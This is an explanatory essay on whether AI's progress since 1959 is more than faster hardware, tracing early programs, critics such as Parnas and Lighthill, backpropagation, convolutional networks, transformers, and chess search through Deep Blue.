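# Progress in artificial intelligence since 1959, and whether success at chess, Jeopardy! and driving is progress toward general intelligence

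## What could computers do in 1959, and what is said to have changed since?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science concerned with making machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. John McCarthy, a mathematician, coined the name for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. By 1959, programs could play checkers, prove theorems and learn to recognise letters of the alphabet. Machines have since beaten the best human players at chess and the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and driverless cars now carry passengers through cities. People who know computers well still disagree about whether these feats are progress toward general intelligence, the ability to do well on many different tasks, including new ones, without being rebuilt for each. Some think they are, while others think the machines have become faster and bigger but little else has changed.

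David Parnas, a software engineer who learned about AI from some of its founders at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, is close to the second camp. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 column in Communications of the ACM, he wrote that "the vast increase in speed, memory capacity, and communications ability" lets computers do things that were unthinkable when he began programming six decades earlier. Programmers then could be proud of a chess program that merely followed the rules and played "badly but correctly", whereas computers can now compete with the best players alive. Parnas does not say that nothing else improved, but he does not list better ideas about intelligence among the causes. He also saw no value in the term AI. He had first heard it more than fifty years earlier and had yet to see a scientific definition.

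Most of the column is about trust. Early AI programs relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but carry no guarantee, and Parnas had watched them fail. In 1967 he sat on the examining committee for a thesis whose program supposedly understood drawings and typed questions about them. He asked to try it himself and kept finding examples that broke it. Herbert Simon, who had supervised the work, replied that the system was not designed for "antagonistic users". Parnas was not impressed by learning either, because a fellow student's penny-matching box could learn and he thought that took no intelligence. He also saw no reason to believe that artificial neural networks, programs made of layers of simple units whose connection strengths come from training, were a practical way to solve problems. That was an odd claim to publish in 2017, a year after AlphaGo, a program built on neural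 networks, had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. This mistake doesn't undermine his worry about trust, but an untrustworthy machine can still be a large advance on anything that ran in 1959.

### Hardware, programs and learning

Speed and memory are properties of hardware, the physical machine, which consists of circuits that do arithmetic and compare numbers, and memory that holds the numbers. A program is the list of instructions that the hardware carries out. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Gilbert Burck (1964) explained in Fortune magazine that a program could include a "conditional transfer", an instruction that makes the machine's next step depend on what it has just computed. The programmer still had to write the rules in "minute and comprehensive detail".

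A program carries out an algorithm, a method definite enough for a machine to follow without judgement. Long division is an example. The same algorithm can run on a slow computer or a fast one, and two algorithms for the same job can differ enormously in the work they take. Someone who searches an alphabetical directory of a million names from the front may have to check all of them to find the right one. Someone who opens it in the middle, discards the half that can't contain the name, and repeats this with what remains needs to check only about twenty, even if both read at the same speed.

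In an ordinary chess program, a person decides how much each piece is worth, for example that a rook is worth five pawns. In a machine learning program, a person writes a procedure that adjusts such values from data or experience, and the program may end up with values that nobody chose. Either kind of program can be a narrow system, meaning that it is built for one task, such as chess, and can do nothing else.

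### The programs of 1959

Much of the early work ran on the IBM 704, a room-sized vacuum-tube machine. It could do roughly 40,000 simple additions a second, and its largest memory held 32,768 words of 36 bits each, a little under 150 kilobytes. The logician Hao Wang reported in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) that a 704 had proved 220 theorems in three minutes, all of them in the propositional calculus, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Machine time was scarce. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose checkers program improved its own scoring of positions with experience, used the 704s on the factory test floor. In *AI, Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (1983), he recalled having them from 11 at night to 7 in the morning, sometimes four at once.

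Herbert Gelernter's geometry prover, another 704 program, had about 20,000 instructions and proved its first theorem in early spring 1959. *Empirical explorations of the geometry theorem machine* (Gelernter, Hansen and Loveland, 1960) reported that the program had since solved a large number of problems from high school textbooks and final examinations.

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wanted something less specialised. They presented their General Problem Solver at a conference in Paris in June 1959, and Computers and Automation (1959) printed the paper the next month. The program treated every problem as one of turning one object into another using permitted operations. It compared the object it had with the one required, picked out the most important difference, looked for an operation that affects that kind of difference, and tried to apply it. If the operation didn't fit,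 making it fit became a smaller problem of the same form, which the program tackled first. They illustrated the idea with a parent who has to get a son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can change. The car needs a new battery to start, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can telephone the shop. In their trigonometry example, the program proved that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, using 33 goals and subgoals.

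The General Problem Solver was "general" in that Newell, Shaw and Simon had separated its problem-solving procedure from the subject matter, so the same procedure worked for both logic and trigonometry. People still had to write out the objects, operations and kinds of difference for each subject, and rank the differences by importance. The researchers had "some hope" that the program might one day manage everyday common-sense thinking.

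Chess programs were further behind. Alex Bernstein's program for the 704 considered seven plausible moves at each turn and looked four plies ahead, a ply being one move by one side. It could play a complete game, but weakly. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and he still held that view in 1964, but Burck reported that year that no chess program played much better than "an advanced novice".

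Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, took a different approach. His perceptron had light sensors, partly random wiring, and connections that grew stronger after successful responses. Without being given rules for telling an A from a B, it got better at recognising letters and numbers with practice, but only within limits that later caused considerable problems.

McCarthy had only a proposal. At a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, he described an "advice taker", a program that would accept statements of fact in a logical language and draw the obvious consequences, so that people could improve it by telling it things. *Programs with Common Sense* (1960) gives the example of a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. From sixteen premises, including that the desk is at home, the car is at home and one can drive within the county, the program was to conclude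 that he should walk to the car and drive. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician in the audience at Teddington, said the paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". McCarthy had not started programming the advice taker, and in a later progress report he and Marvin Minsky, his colleague at MIT, were still writing about the programming language they intended to use.

McCarthy's ultimate aim was to make programs that learn from experience as effectively as people do, but he acknowledged that there was a long way to go. He wrote that it was not hard to get a machine to make simple changes "of a kind which has been anticipated by the programmer," as Samuel's checkers program did. No scheme yet built or proposed could discover a principle as abstract as the opposition, which strong checkers players use.

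By 1959, researchers had already begun work on search, logical reasoning, learning and networks modelled on the brain. A sceptic can fairly ask whether the following decades added anything except computers powerful enough to run these methods.

### Samuel checks his forecasts

In 1964 Samuel published forecasts for 1984. They appeared in New Scientist and included movies on demand, according to Gizmodo's *This IBM Scientist Predicted Netflix Before The Internet Even Existed*. AI Magazine reprinted the article, *The Banishment of Paper-Work*, in June 1983. That year Samuel, who was 81, graded his predictions in a talk to AI researchers.

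| Forecast for 1984 | Samuel's verdict in 1983 |
|---|---|
| Computers 100 to 1,000 times as fast | True: the machines of 1983 bracketed the range |
| About one-hundredth of the volume | "Just about right" |
| Much cheaper | True, by a factor of about 1,000 |
| Large memories | True |
| Small personal computers that double as terminals for central data banks | True |
| Computers that learn from their experience | False |
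| Computers that converse freely with people | False |
| Automatic translation of telephone calls | False |

In an April draft of the talk, *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, Samuel wrote more bluntly that he had "completely missed the mark" on artificial intelligence. He thought his AI predictions were nearly as far from coming true as on the day he made them. The state of machine learning distressed him most. The *Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, the field's main reference work, stated that "in general, learning is not noticeable in AI systems". Its third volume did cover research on learning, but it gave what Samuel called an embarrassing amount of space to his own work from twenty years earlier.

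Samuel's review is some of the best early evidence that only the hardware was improving, because he was an insider judging his own published forecasts. He found that hardware had advanced as he expected but machine intelligence had not. He had a motive to be gloomy, since his talk was meant to get more people working on learning, but the *Handbook*'s editors had no such motive and agreed with him about working systems. Samuel also acknowledged that much of the research of those years was good. It hadn't yet reached the programs people used, which relied mostly on knowledge that experts had supplied piece by piece.

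His explanation, however, is hard to reconcile with the view that speed alone accounts for progress in AI. Samuel said that a telephone translation system would be technically feasible in 1983 "if we only knew how". Machines had become hundreds of times faster, but the added speed had not brought learning and conversation. Something more than speed probably brought them later, unless the computers of 1983 were still below some threshold that nobody had located, a possibility Samuel doesn't discuss. For the year 2000 he forecast pocket computers that would double as telephones, and he left the future of AI "as an exercise for the reader".

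### Four claims and how to test them

Samuel also shows why the sceptical view needs to be separated into distinct beliefs. In 1962 he had written that existing machines could probably already outperform people at most mental activity, "were we but smart enough to write the right kinds of programs", so he evidently did not think hardware was the obstacle. Yet he was just as firm that the people who programmed a machine deserved the credit for anything clever it did. Someone can hold either belief without the other, and the sceptical view also includes separate beliefs about understanding and generality.

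The speed-and-size claim is that computers since the late 1950s have improved only in speed and memory. One can test this by running an old program on a modern machine and a modern program on an old one. If the old program on the modern machine keeps up with the best current systems, the claim is right. If the modern program beats the old one on equal hardware, something else has improved too. Checkers seems to support the claim. Chinook, a University of Alberta program that became champion by forfeit in 1994, searched at least 19 plies ahead and had stored outcomes for more than 443 billion endgame positions. Its strength lay entirely in large memory and fast computation, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012). The test is harder to interpret when a method is useless until machines are fast enough to run it, because it then makes little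 sense to ask whether the method or the hardware produced the improvement.

According to the programmer argument, any intelligence a program shows belongs to the people who wrote it. In 1964 Burck reported Samuel's version, which is that people must be smarter than their machines to make machines that appear smarter than people. Samuel's checkers program consistently beat him, but he put that down to its memory, accuracy and speed, so a program's ability to beat its author isn't enough to refute the argument. The argument is stronger when someone can trace a program's good decisions to rules that a person wrote down, and weaker when the program finds something its authors neither knew nor could have stated. McCarthy set roughly that second standard with the opposition in checkers. Parnas recalls that AI teachers in the 1960s told students to interview people about how they distinguish an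 "8" from a "B" and then program the answers. The rules consistently failed. People could tell the characters apart but couldn't explain how they did it. If a program now reads handwriting well, its skill can't consist of rules that its programmers knew how to state.

Whether the machines understand anything is harder to test, because people disagree about what understanding requires. One approach is to ask a system questions its makers didn't expect, as Parnas did with the thesis program in 1967. Failure on small variations supports the claim that the machines don't understand. Success counts against it only for people who accept behaviour as evidence, and Parnas has a reason not to. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote Eliza, a program that imitated a psychotherapist well enough that some users took it for a person. Parnas denies that it was intelligent because it had no information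 about the topics it discussed and deduced nothing from what people told it. Both can be checked by inspecting a program, so a system that has information about its subject and draws conclusions from it would count against the claim by his own standard. It would not persuade someone who believes that understanding requires consciousness or a living body, and test scores can't settle that philosophical disagreement.

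The last claim is that success at narrow tasks does not lead to general intelligence. Minsky held a similar view. According to American Scientist, he told an interviewer in the late 1990s that the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". A chess program that can't play checkers is not general. The open question is whether work on such programs produced methods that were later used in systems with a wider range. Evidence that the methods were never used beyond the game they were built for would support the claim, as would broad systems developed without methods from narrow ones. A system that handles many tasks using methods traceable to a game-playing program would count against it. How general the later system is depends on how much work people must do before it can take on something new. By that measure, the General Problem Solver was less general than its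 name suggests, because someone had to write up each new subject before the program could work on it.

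## Which methods of today's AI did not exist in 1959?

At least four methods behind today's systems came after 1959: backpropagation, convolutional networks, attention, and pretraining on text. If the speed-and-size claim is right, a modern computer without any modern programs would have given Samuel and Rosenblatt everything they lacked in 1959. Backpropagation is the best test of the claim, because the obstacle it removed can be written down in four lines of arithmetic.

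### What one layer of weights cannot do

A unit in a simple neural network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). Its weights are w₁ and w₂ and its threshold is t, so it switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t. The task is to switch on when exactly one input is on. Each possible pair of input values puts a condition on the weights and threshold.

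| x₁ | x₂ | Output wanted | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | on | w₁ > t |
| 0 | 1 | on | w₂ > t |
| 1 | 1 | off | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. By the first condition, t is zero or more, so 2t is at least t, and w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the last condition. No weights and threshold can satisfy all four conditions, so a faster computer would not find any either.

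Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit receives each input with a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are on. It connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit also receives each input directly with a weight of 1, and has a threshold of 0.5. When one input is on, the output unit receives 1 and switches on, but when both are on, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off.

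Rosenblatt's machines did have units between input and output. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) described a "retina" of light-sensitive points, association units wired to random points on it, and response units that gave the answer. Learning changed how strongly each association unit acted on the responses, while the random wiring stayed fixed. If that wiring happened to produce an association unit that fired only when both inputs were on, a perceptron could do the task in the table. The common statement that perceptrons can't do it is true only of perceptrons without association units.

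Relying on chance required too many units, though. Rosenblatt noted that a simple perceptron grouped patterns by the area they shared and not by their outlines, so it could not connect a square on the left with the same square on the right. In 1962 he acknowledged that his machines needed a characteristic set of association units for every complete scene they might meet. The Mark 1, the version he built in hardware, had a retina of 400 points, which can form 2⁴⁰⁰ on-off patterns, a number with 121 digits. More hardware would have helped a little, but nobody could build enough. Minsky and Seymour Papert, his colleague at MIT, later proved that a perceptron cannot do some tasks if each of its association units is connected to only a small part of the retina. For example, telling whether the number of lit points is odd or even requires at least one unit connected to every point.

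By 1961 it was common knowledge in the field that a network with enough layers could compute any such function, and that nobody had a general way to train the layers in between. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried for years to find one and gave up in the mid-1960s, as did a group at the Stanford Research Institute. Both groups were also short of computer time, but Widrow recalled decades later that he couldn't imagine any way to train those layers.

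### Training the layers in between

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed that a fairly simple procedure, back-propagation, could train neural networks with hidden layers. David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently found variants, and Paul Werbos had tried without success to interest people in a similar technique in the 1970s.

Each of their units turns a total input of x into an output of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 instead of jumping from off to on. Even a tiny change to a weight therefore changes the output slightly, and calculus gives the direction and size of that change. If a unit jumps, a tiny change to a weight usually changes nothing, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

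Take the smallest possible case, in which an input of 1 feeds a middle unit through a weight a = 0, and the middle unit feeds an output unit through a weight b = 1. The middle unit's total is 0, so its output is 0.5. The output unit's total is then also 0.5, so its output is 0.622. Suppose the right answer is 1. Rumelhart and his co-authors measured error as half the square of the difference, and the update goes like this:

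1. The output is 0.378 too low. The slope of the curve at that point is 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.235. Multiplying the shortfall by the slope gives 0.089, the rate at which the error falls as the output unit's total rises.
2. The weight b multiplies the middle unit's output of 0.5, so the rate for b is 0.089 × 0.5 = 0.044.
3. To reach a, carry the 0.089 back through b, which is 1, then multiply by the middle unit's slope of 0.25 and by the input of 1. The rate for a is 0.022.
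4. Change each weight by its rate times a chosen step size, here 1. Now a is 0.022 and b is 1.044, and the output rises from 0.622 to 0.629.

Widrow's group had lacked step 3, which calculates how much a weight deep inside the network contributes to an error visible only at the output. If a middle unit feeds several others, one adds up what comes back from each, and repeats the calculation through every layer of the network.

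In one test, the network had to determine whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its centre, which a single layer can't do. With two middle units, it learned the task in 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. Matching inputs on either side of the centre ended up with equal and opposite weights, so symmetrical patterns cancelled out. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, which ensured that no other pattern cancelled. The network started with random weights and learned this ratio during training.

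The training also required little computation. The 1,425 passes come to 91,200 presentations, or about 14 million arithmetic steps at perhaps 150 steps each. An IBM 704, which did 40,000 additions a second, would have finished in about an hour even if each step took ten times as long as an addition. The problem is a toy, but a 1959 computer could have been trained to solve it if anyone had known the method, and the speed-and-size claim does not account for such a case.

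A second network learned facts, such as who is whose aunt, about two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. Rumelhart and colleagues trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, and it got the other four right. The input had a separate unit for each person and contained nothing about age or nationality, but some middle units came to represent nationality, generation and branch of the family. No programmer had defined those features, though learning them is far more modest than discovering the opposition in checkers, McCarthy's example of a principle no learning scheme could find.

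The method is not guaranteed to find the weights that give the lowest error. It adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error, and it can stop where no small step helps, even if other weights would do better. Rumelhart and his colleagues acknowledged this, but said it rarely caused trouble except in networks with barely enough connections for the task.

### Photographs

Convolutional networks address the perceptron's trouble with position by using the same weights everywhere in an image. One unit might take input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels through 25 weights that come to detect a vertical edge. The network applies those 25 weights at every position to map where the edges are. The next layer processes this map in the same way and can detect corners and other combinations of edges. A unit wired to every pixel of a 100-by-100 image would need 10,000 weights, and learning to detect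 an edge in one corner would not help it detect one in another. Kunihiko Fukushima built a similar network in Japan around 1980. In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train one to read handwritten digits.

Photographs took much longer. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people had labelled by subject. According to a 2017 reprint of the paper, the network had 60 million weights and five convolutional layers, and they trained it on 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. On test pictures from the 2010 ImageNet contest, its five best guesses did not include the right label 17.0% of the time. In the 2012 contest, a version of it had an error of 15.3% by the same measure, against 26.2% for the next best entry. Those contest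 figures come from a set of online notes on the paper, also titled *ImageNet classification with deep convolutional neural networks*, which contrasts the network's learned features with the hand-designed ones that earlier systems relied on.

### Text

In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, repeated a puzzle from Terry Winograd of MIT. City councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration, either because "they feared violence" or because "they advocated revolution". Readers need some knowledge of politics to tell that "they" means the councilmen in the first case and the women in the second. Michie concluded that to interpret any text, a program might need anything that the people who write texts know. A program therefore needs a way to connect words that may be far apart and a source for that knowledge.

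The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, connects words through a step called attention. Earlier networks for text, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory) of 1997, read one word at a time and kept a running summary, so they could not recover anything the summary had lost. A transformer uses learned weights to compute three lists of numbers for each word, called its query, key and value. To process a word, it compares that word's query with the key of each earlier word by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. It turns these scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the words' values in those proportions.

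Suppose, for illustration, that "councilmen" scores 2 and "women" scores 1, and ignore the other words. "Councilmen" then gets a share of e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%, and "women" gets 27%. The network then adds information to "feared" that comes mostly from "councilmen". "Advocated" has a different query, so it could draw mainly on "women". A real transformer repeats this many times across many layers, and the results are seldom this neat. Any word can draw directly on any earlier one, and in training the network can process all the words of a passage at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel.

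The transformer helps more on bigger machines, so its share of the credit for AI's progress isn't fixed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers and LSTMs. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much calculation as the transformer to predict text moderately well, and 29 times as much to predict it better.

Pretraining gives the network its knowledge. The network reads a passage, guesses the next word, and adjusts its weights by backpropagation when it is wrong. The text contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. A network that has learned what councilmen tend to worry about will guess better what comes after "they feared" in a sentence about them. Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of English sentences around 1950. From about 2018, researchers pretrained transformers on very large collections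 of text and used the same weights for translation, answering questions and many other tasks, with little or no further training.

### When the critics were right

Neural networks produced little for two decades after Widrow's group gave up, and by the early 1970s critics were attacking the rest of the field too. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside AI, for his opinion. After two months of reading and correspondence, he concluded in the *Lighthill Report* (1973) that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised". Machines could recognise speech only from tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. Recognising handwriting appeared "completely out of reach". Governments had spent enormous sums on machine translation with very little useful result, and the best chess programs played like experienced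 club amateurs.

Lighthill's main explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the very rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. If every step of a proof offers ten choices, a machine a thousand times as fast gets only three steps further in the same time. In theorem proving, Lighthill wrote, the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". The best-known critic of the period thought that speed was getting researchers almost nowhere, so his account gives little support to the view that speed explains what came later.

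He did see good work in programs that people had given detailed knowledge of one subject. His main example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectra, measurements of the fragments the molecules break into. Michie wrote that it outperformed postdoctoral chemists on certain classes of organic compounds. One of its rules, useful only in chemistry, excluded a particular chain of carbon and oxygen atoms unless the spectrum had peaks in two particular places.

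McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied that Lighthill had overlooked the field's goal, the study of problem solving as such, and that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start. But he called AI "only moderately successful" and didn't claim that its results were much better than Lighthill had said. He also complained of the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes a paper that never properly explains how the program works.

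British universities and their funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. The US Defense Department's research agency, which had paid for most American AI research since the early 1960s, cut its support for robotics in the 1970s.

Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, which applied DENDRAL's approach to business. Programmers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. One such system, XCON, was valuable to Digital Equipment Corporation, which used it to work out which parts each computer order needed. But every new subject needed a new set of rules, the rules needed constant upkeep, and the programs generally couldn't detect questions their rules didn't cover. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs collapsed in 1987, and military funding shrank soon afterwards.

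A critic could fairly have reported little progress in machine learning from about 1965 to 1985, as Samuel did in 1983. Well into the 2000s, a critic could also fairly have reported little progress toward programs with broad ability, meaning ones that could see, converse or take on a new subject. Lighthill reported that most people studying general problem solving thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that could learn and handle a large store of knowledge before the end of the century, and they were right. But methods had advanced since 1959, and by the late 1990s banks were using convolutional networks to read cheques. The complaint that results had barely improved stopped being fair for photographs in 2012 and for language by about 2020.

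### Was it size after all?

A sceptic can answer that the essential ideas already existed in 1959. That year, Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it in eight or ten hours of machine time. He found that letting the program play against itself was especially useful early on. His way of correcting its scores was a precursor of what Richard Sutton named temporal-difference learning in 1988. Alpha-beta search, which lets a game program skip moves that can't affect its choice, also dates from the 1950s. Samuel even wrote that neural networks should lead to general-purpose learning machines, but he saw an obstacle in their size, because the networks people could then build were far smaller than those of animals.

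The 2012 network used convolution and backpropagation, both more than twenty years old by then. The biggest changes since LeCun's digit reader were graphics chips, which made it practical to train such a large network, and more than a million labelled photographs. Krizhevsky and colleagues also added a new technique, now known as dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't simply memorise its examples. It helped, but few people would say that the lack of it had held the field back for two decades.

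The delay between 1989 and 2012 was mostly a wait for hardware and data, so new ideas alone don't explain the history of AI in those years.

But the speed-and-size claim starts in the late 1950s, and it doesn't explain the gap between 1959 and 1986. Rosenblatt's perceptron would still have learned only in its last layer on the chips of 2012. Samuel was right that networks needed to be bigger, but nobody in 1959 knew how to train every layer of a bigger one. Backpropagation is an application of the chain rule, which is taught in basic calculus, but knowing the chain rule wasn't enough to discover it. Widrow knew the chain rule, and he and his student Marcian Hoff had used calculus to derive their own method for training a single layer, but they didn't find a way to train two.

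So the claim is false as stated, but a weaker version is defensible. Several of the most important ideas since 1959 gave unimpressive results until computers were powerful enough to run them at scale, and a critic in 2000 who judged by results had no good way of knowing which of them would work.

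## How does a chess program choose a move, and how did Deep Blue win?

In May 1997 an IBM computer called Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, had worked out the basic method almost half a century earlier, but it was another idea that had to wait for faster machines. Shannon (1950) predicted in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that a skilful chess machine would force people either to admit that thinking could be mechanised or to narrow what they meant by "thinking".

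### Looking ahead

In principle, a computer could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end of the game. Shannon counted about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move and one reply give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked a million lines a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A practical program therefore looks only a few moves ahead and estimates who is winning:

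1. List every legal move in the current position.
2. For each move, list every legal reply, then every answer to each reply, and so on down to a chosen depth. The result is a branching diagram, the game tree.
3. Give each position at the end of a branch a score, positive if White is better off and negative if Black is.
4. Work back from the ends. Where it is Black's turn, keep the lowest score, because Black will choose what is worst for White. Where it is White's turn, keep the highest.

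Programmers call the fourth step minimax. Here is a tree two plies deep, in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The scores are in pawns.

```
White's move                Black's reply       Score
                        ┌── reply 1             +0.5
A: quiet pawn move  ────┼── reply 2             +0.3
                        └── reply 3             +0.8

                        ┌── pawn takes queen    −8.0
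B: queen takes pawn ────┼── reply 2             (skipped)
                        └── reply 3             (skipped)

                        ┌── reply 1             +0.9
C: knight move      ────┼── reply 2             +0.4
                        └── reply 3             +0.6
```

Move A is worth only +0.3, because Black will pick the second reply. Move C is worth +0.4, so the program plays C.

A program can save work on move B because it has already found that A guarantees White +0.3. The first reply to B wins White's queen for a pawn and scores −8, so the program can drop B without scoring the other two replies. Black wouldn't choose a reply that scored +5, and one that scored −20 would only make B worse for White. The program scores seven positions instead of nine and still makes the same choice. This method is called alpha-beta search, after two limits the program updates as it searches: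 alpha is the score White can already count on, and beta is the score Black can already count on.

In a real search, skipping a reply also skips the whole tree of moves below it, so the savings multiply. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* says that a typical position offers 30 to 40 legal moves, but good cutoffs reduce the effective number at each ply to about 6. At Deep Blue's speed of about 200 million positions a second, looking 12 plies ahead would take more than 500 years with 35 moves at every ply, but about 11 seconds with 6. Alpha-beta search dates from the 1950s, so it doesn't refute the speed-and-size claim, but Deep Blue's speed would have been of little use without it.

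The savings depend on trying good moves first. If the program had started with B, it would have had no other move to compare B with and would have had to score all three replies. Programs therefore try moves that caused cutoffs in similar positions before they try others. They also store each position's score, because different orders of moves often lead to the same position.

Stopping the search at a fixed depth can make a program misjudge a position. In Shannon's example, if the search ends just after White takes Black's queen, White seems to be a queen ahead, although Black is about to take White's queen. He proposed following captures until the position settled down, and only then scoring it. It is harder to stop a program from pushing a loss beyond the depth of its search. A program that is about to lose a bishop may find pointless checks that delay the loss just long enough, and then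 score the position as if the bishop were safe.

### Scoring a position

The evaluation function is the formula that produces the scores. Shannon's example gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, values he took from ordinary chess teaching. He set the king at 200 so that checkmate would outweigh everything else. He subtracted half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, and added a tenth of a point for each legal move, a measure of mobility. He called those last two weights "merely the writer's rough estimate".

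Suppose White has an extra knight, Black has two extra pawns, and White's king has lost the pawns that sheltered it.

| Feature | Points for White |
|---|---|
| Material: a knight against two pawns | 3 − 2 = +1.0 |
| Mobility: 36 legal moves against 30 | 6 × 0.1 = +0.6 |
| Pawn structure: one more isolated pawn | −0.5 |
| King safety: no pawn cover | −0.7 |
| Total | +0.4 |

Shannon's formula had no term for king safety, so the figure for it is invented. He did list an exposed king among the weaknesses a player should consider, and later programs included a term for king safety.

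A person chose every feature and weight in this formula. Samuel's checkers program, which adjusted its own weights, was an early exception. Chess programmers continued to choose the features themselves up through Deep Blue, though they sometimes used strong players' games to help set the weights.

### From beginner to grandmaster

Shannon described two ways to search. A program could examine every move to a fixed depth, or it could discard unpromising moves and follow the important lines further, which is closer to what people do. A program at Los Alamos used the first method in 1956, on a 6-by-6 board without bishops. It looked two moves ahead for each side, added up material and mobility, and applied minimax, according to *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1988; first published in 1958). Bernstein's program, with its seven plausible moves, used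 the second method. So did Newell, Shaw and Simon's program, which used well-known chess strategies to reduce the number of moves it explored, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning*.

Selection seemed sensible when machines were slow, but a program that uses rules to discard unpromising moves can miss the one move that matters, and nobody could write reliable enough rules. Mac Hack, a selective program from MIT, was better than most casual players in 1967, as *Computer Chess and Search* recounts. Between 1968 and 1973, programs gained almost nothing on human players. In 1973, David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University abandoned selection and had their program examine every move. Its successor, Chess 4.7, was the strongest program of the late 1970s.

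Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, a scale on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the points in their games. Regan gives 2200 as the usual threshold for a master and 2500 as the requirement for a grandmaster. The ratings below are approximate, and those from 1978 to 1989 use the American scale, which differs somewhat from the international one.

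| Program | Year | Playing strength |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein's program | about 1957 | Beginner |
| Mac Hack | 1967 | Above most casual players |
| Chess 4.7 | 1978 | 2000 |
| Belle | 1983 | 2250 |
| HiTech | 1988 | 2400 |
| Deep Thought | 1989 | 2550 |
| Deep Blue | 1997 | 2800, judging by one match |

In 1968 David Levy, an international master rated 2380, bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating Chess 4.7, although he lost one game to it. The next programs relied on special hardware. Belle, which Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Labs, generated moves with dedicated circuits. HiTech, from Hans Berliner's group at Carnegie Mellon University, searched at about the same speed as Belle but recognised more features of a position.

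Graduate students at the same university built Deep Thought. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalled that one of his original aims was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. In January 1988 a journalist asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered, "No way". Ten months later Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title (Hsu, Campbell and colleagues, 1990, *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*). Kasparov still won both of his games against Deep Thought in 1989, the year Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell joined IBM to build a better machine.

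### What went into Deep Blue

The 1997 machine had 30 linked IBM processors, each controlling 16 custom chess chips, 480 in all. The processors searched the first part of the tree and passed positions to the chips, which searched the last few plies (single moves by one side) and scored the resulting positions. Together they examined about 200 million positions a second, twice as many as the 1996 version. In the middle of a game, Deep Blue typically searched six to eight moves ahead for each side, and much further along lines with forced replies.

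By then Hsu no longer put speed first. He and his colleagues tried to give each chip every evaluation term they could find in chess books, and they added terms for known weaknesses of computers. The evaluation function had about 8,000 parts, many for special kinds of position. The team used master games to help set their values and did much of the tuning by hand, with advice from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Three other grandmasters, Miguel Illescas, John Fedorowicz and Nick de Firmian, worked on Deep Blue's opening book, a store of prepared moves for about 4,000 positions. For other openings it could use a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games.

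| Who or what supplied it | Parts of Deep Blue |
|---|---|
| Chess experts | The opening book, the grandmaster games, and advice on what makes a position good |
| Engineers | The chips, the rules of chess in circuit form, the search method, and most of the work of turning chess knowledge into terms and weights |
| The machine during play | Which lines to follow further, the score of each position it reached, the replies to expect, and the move |

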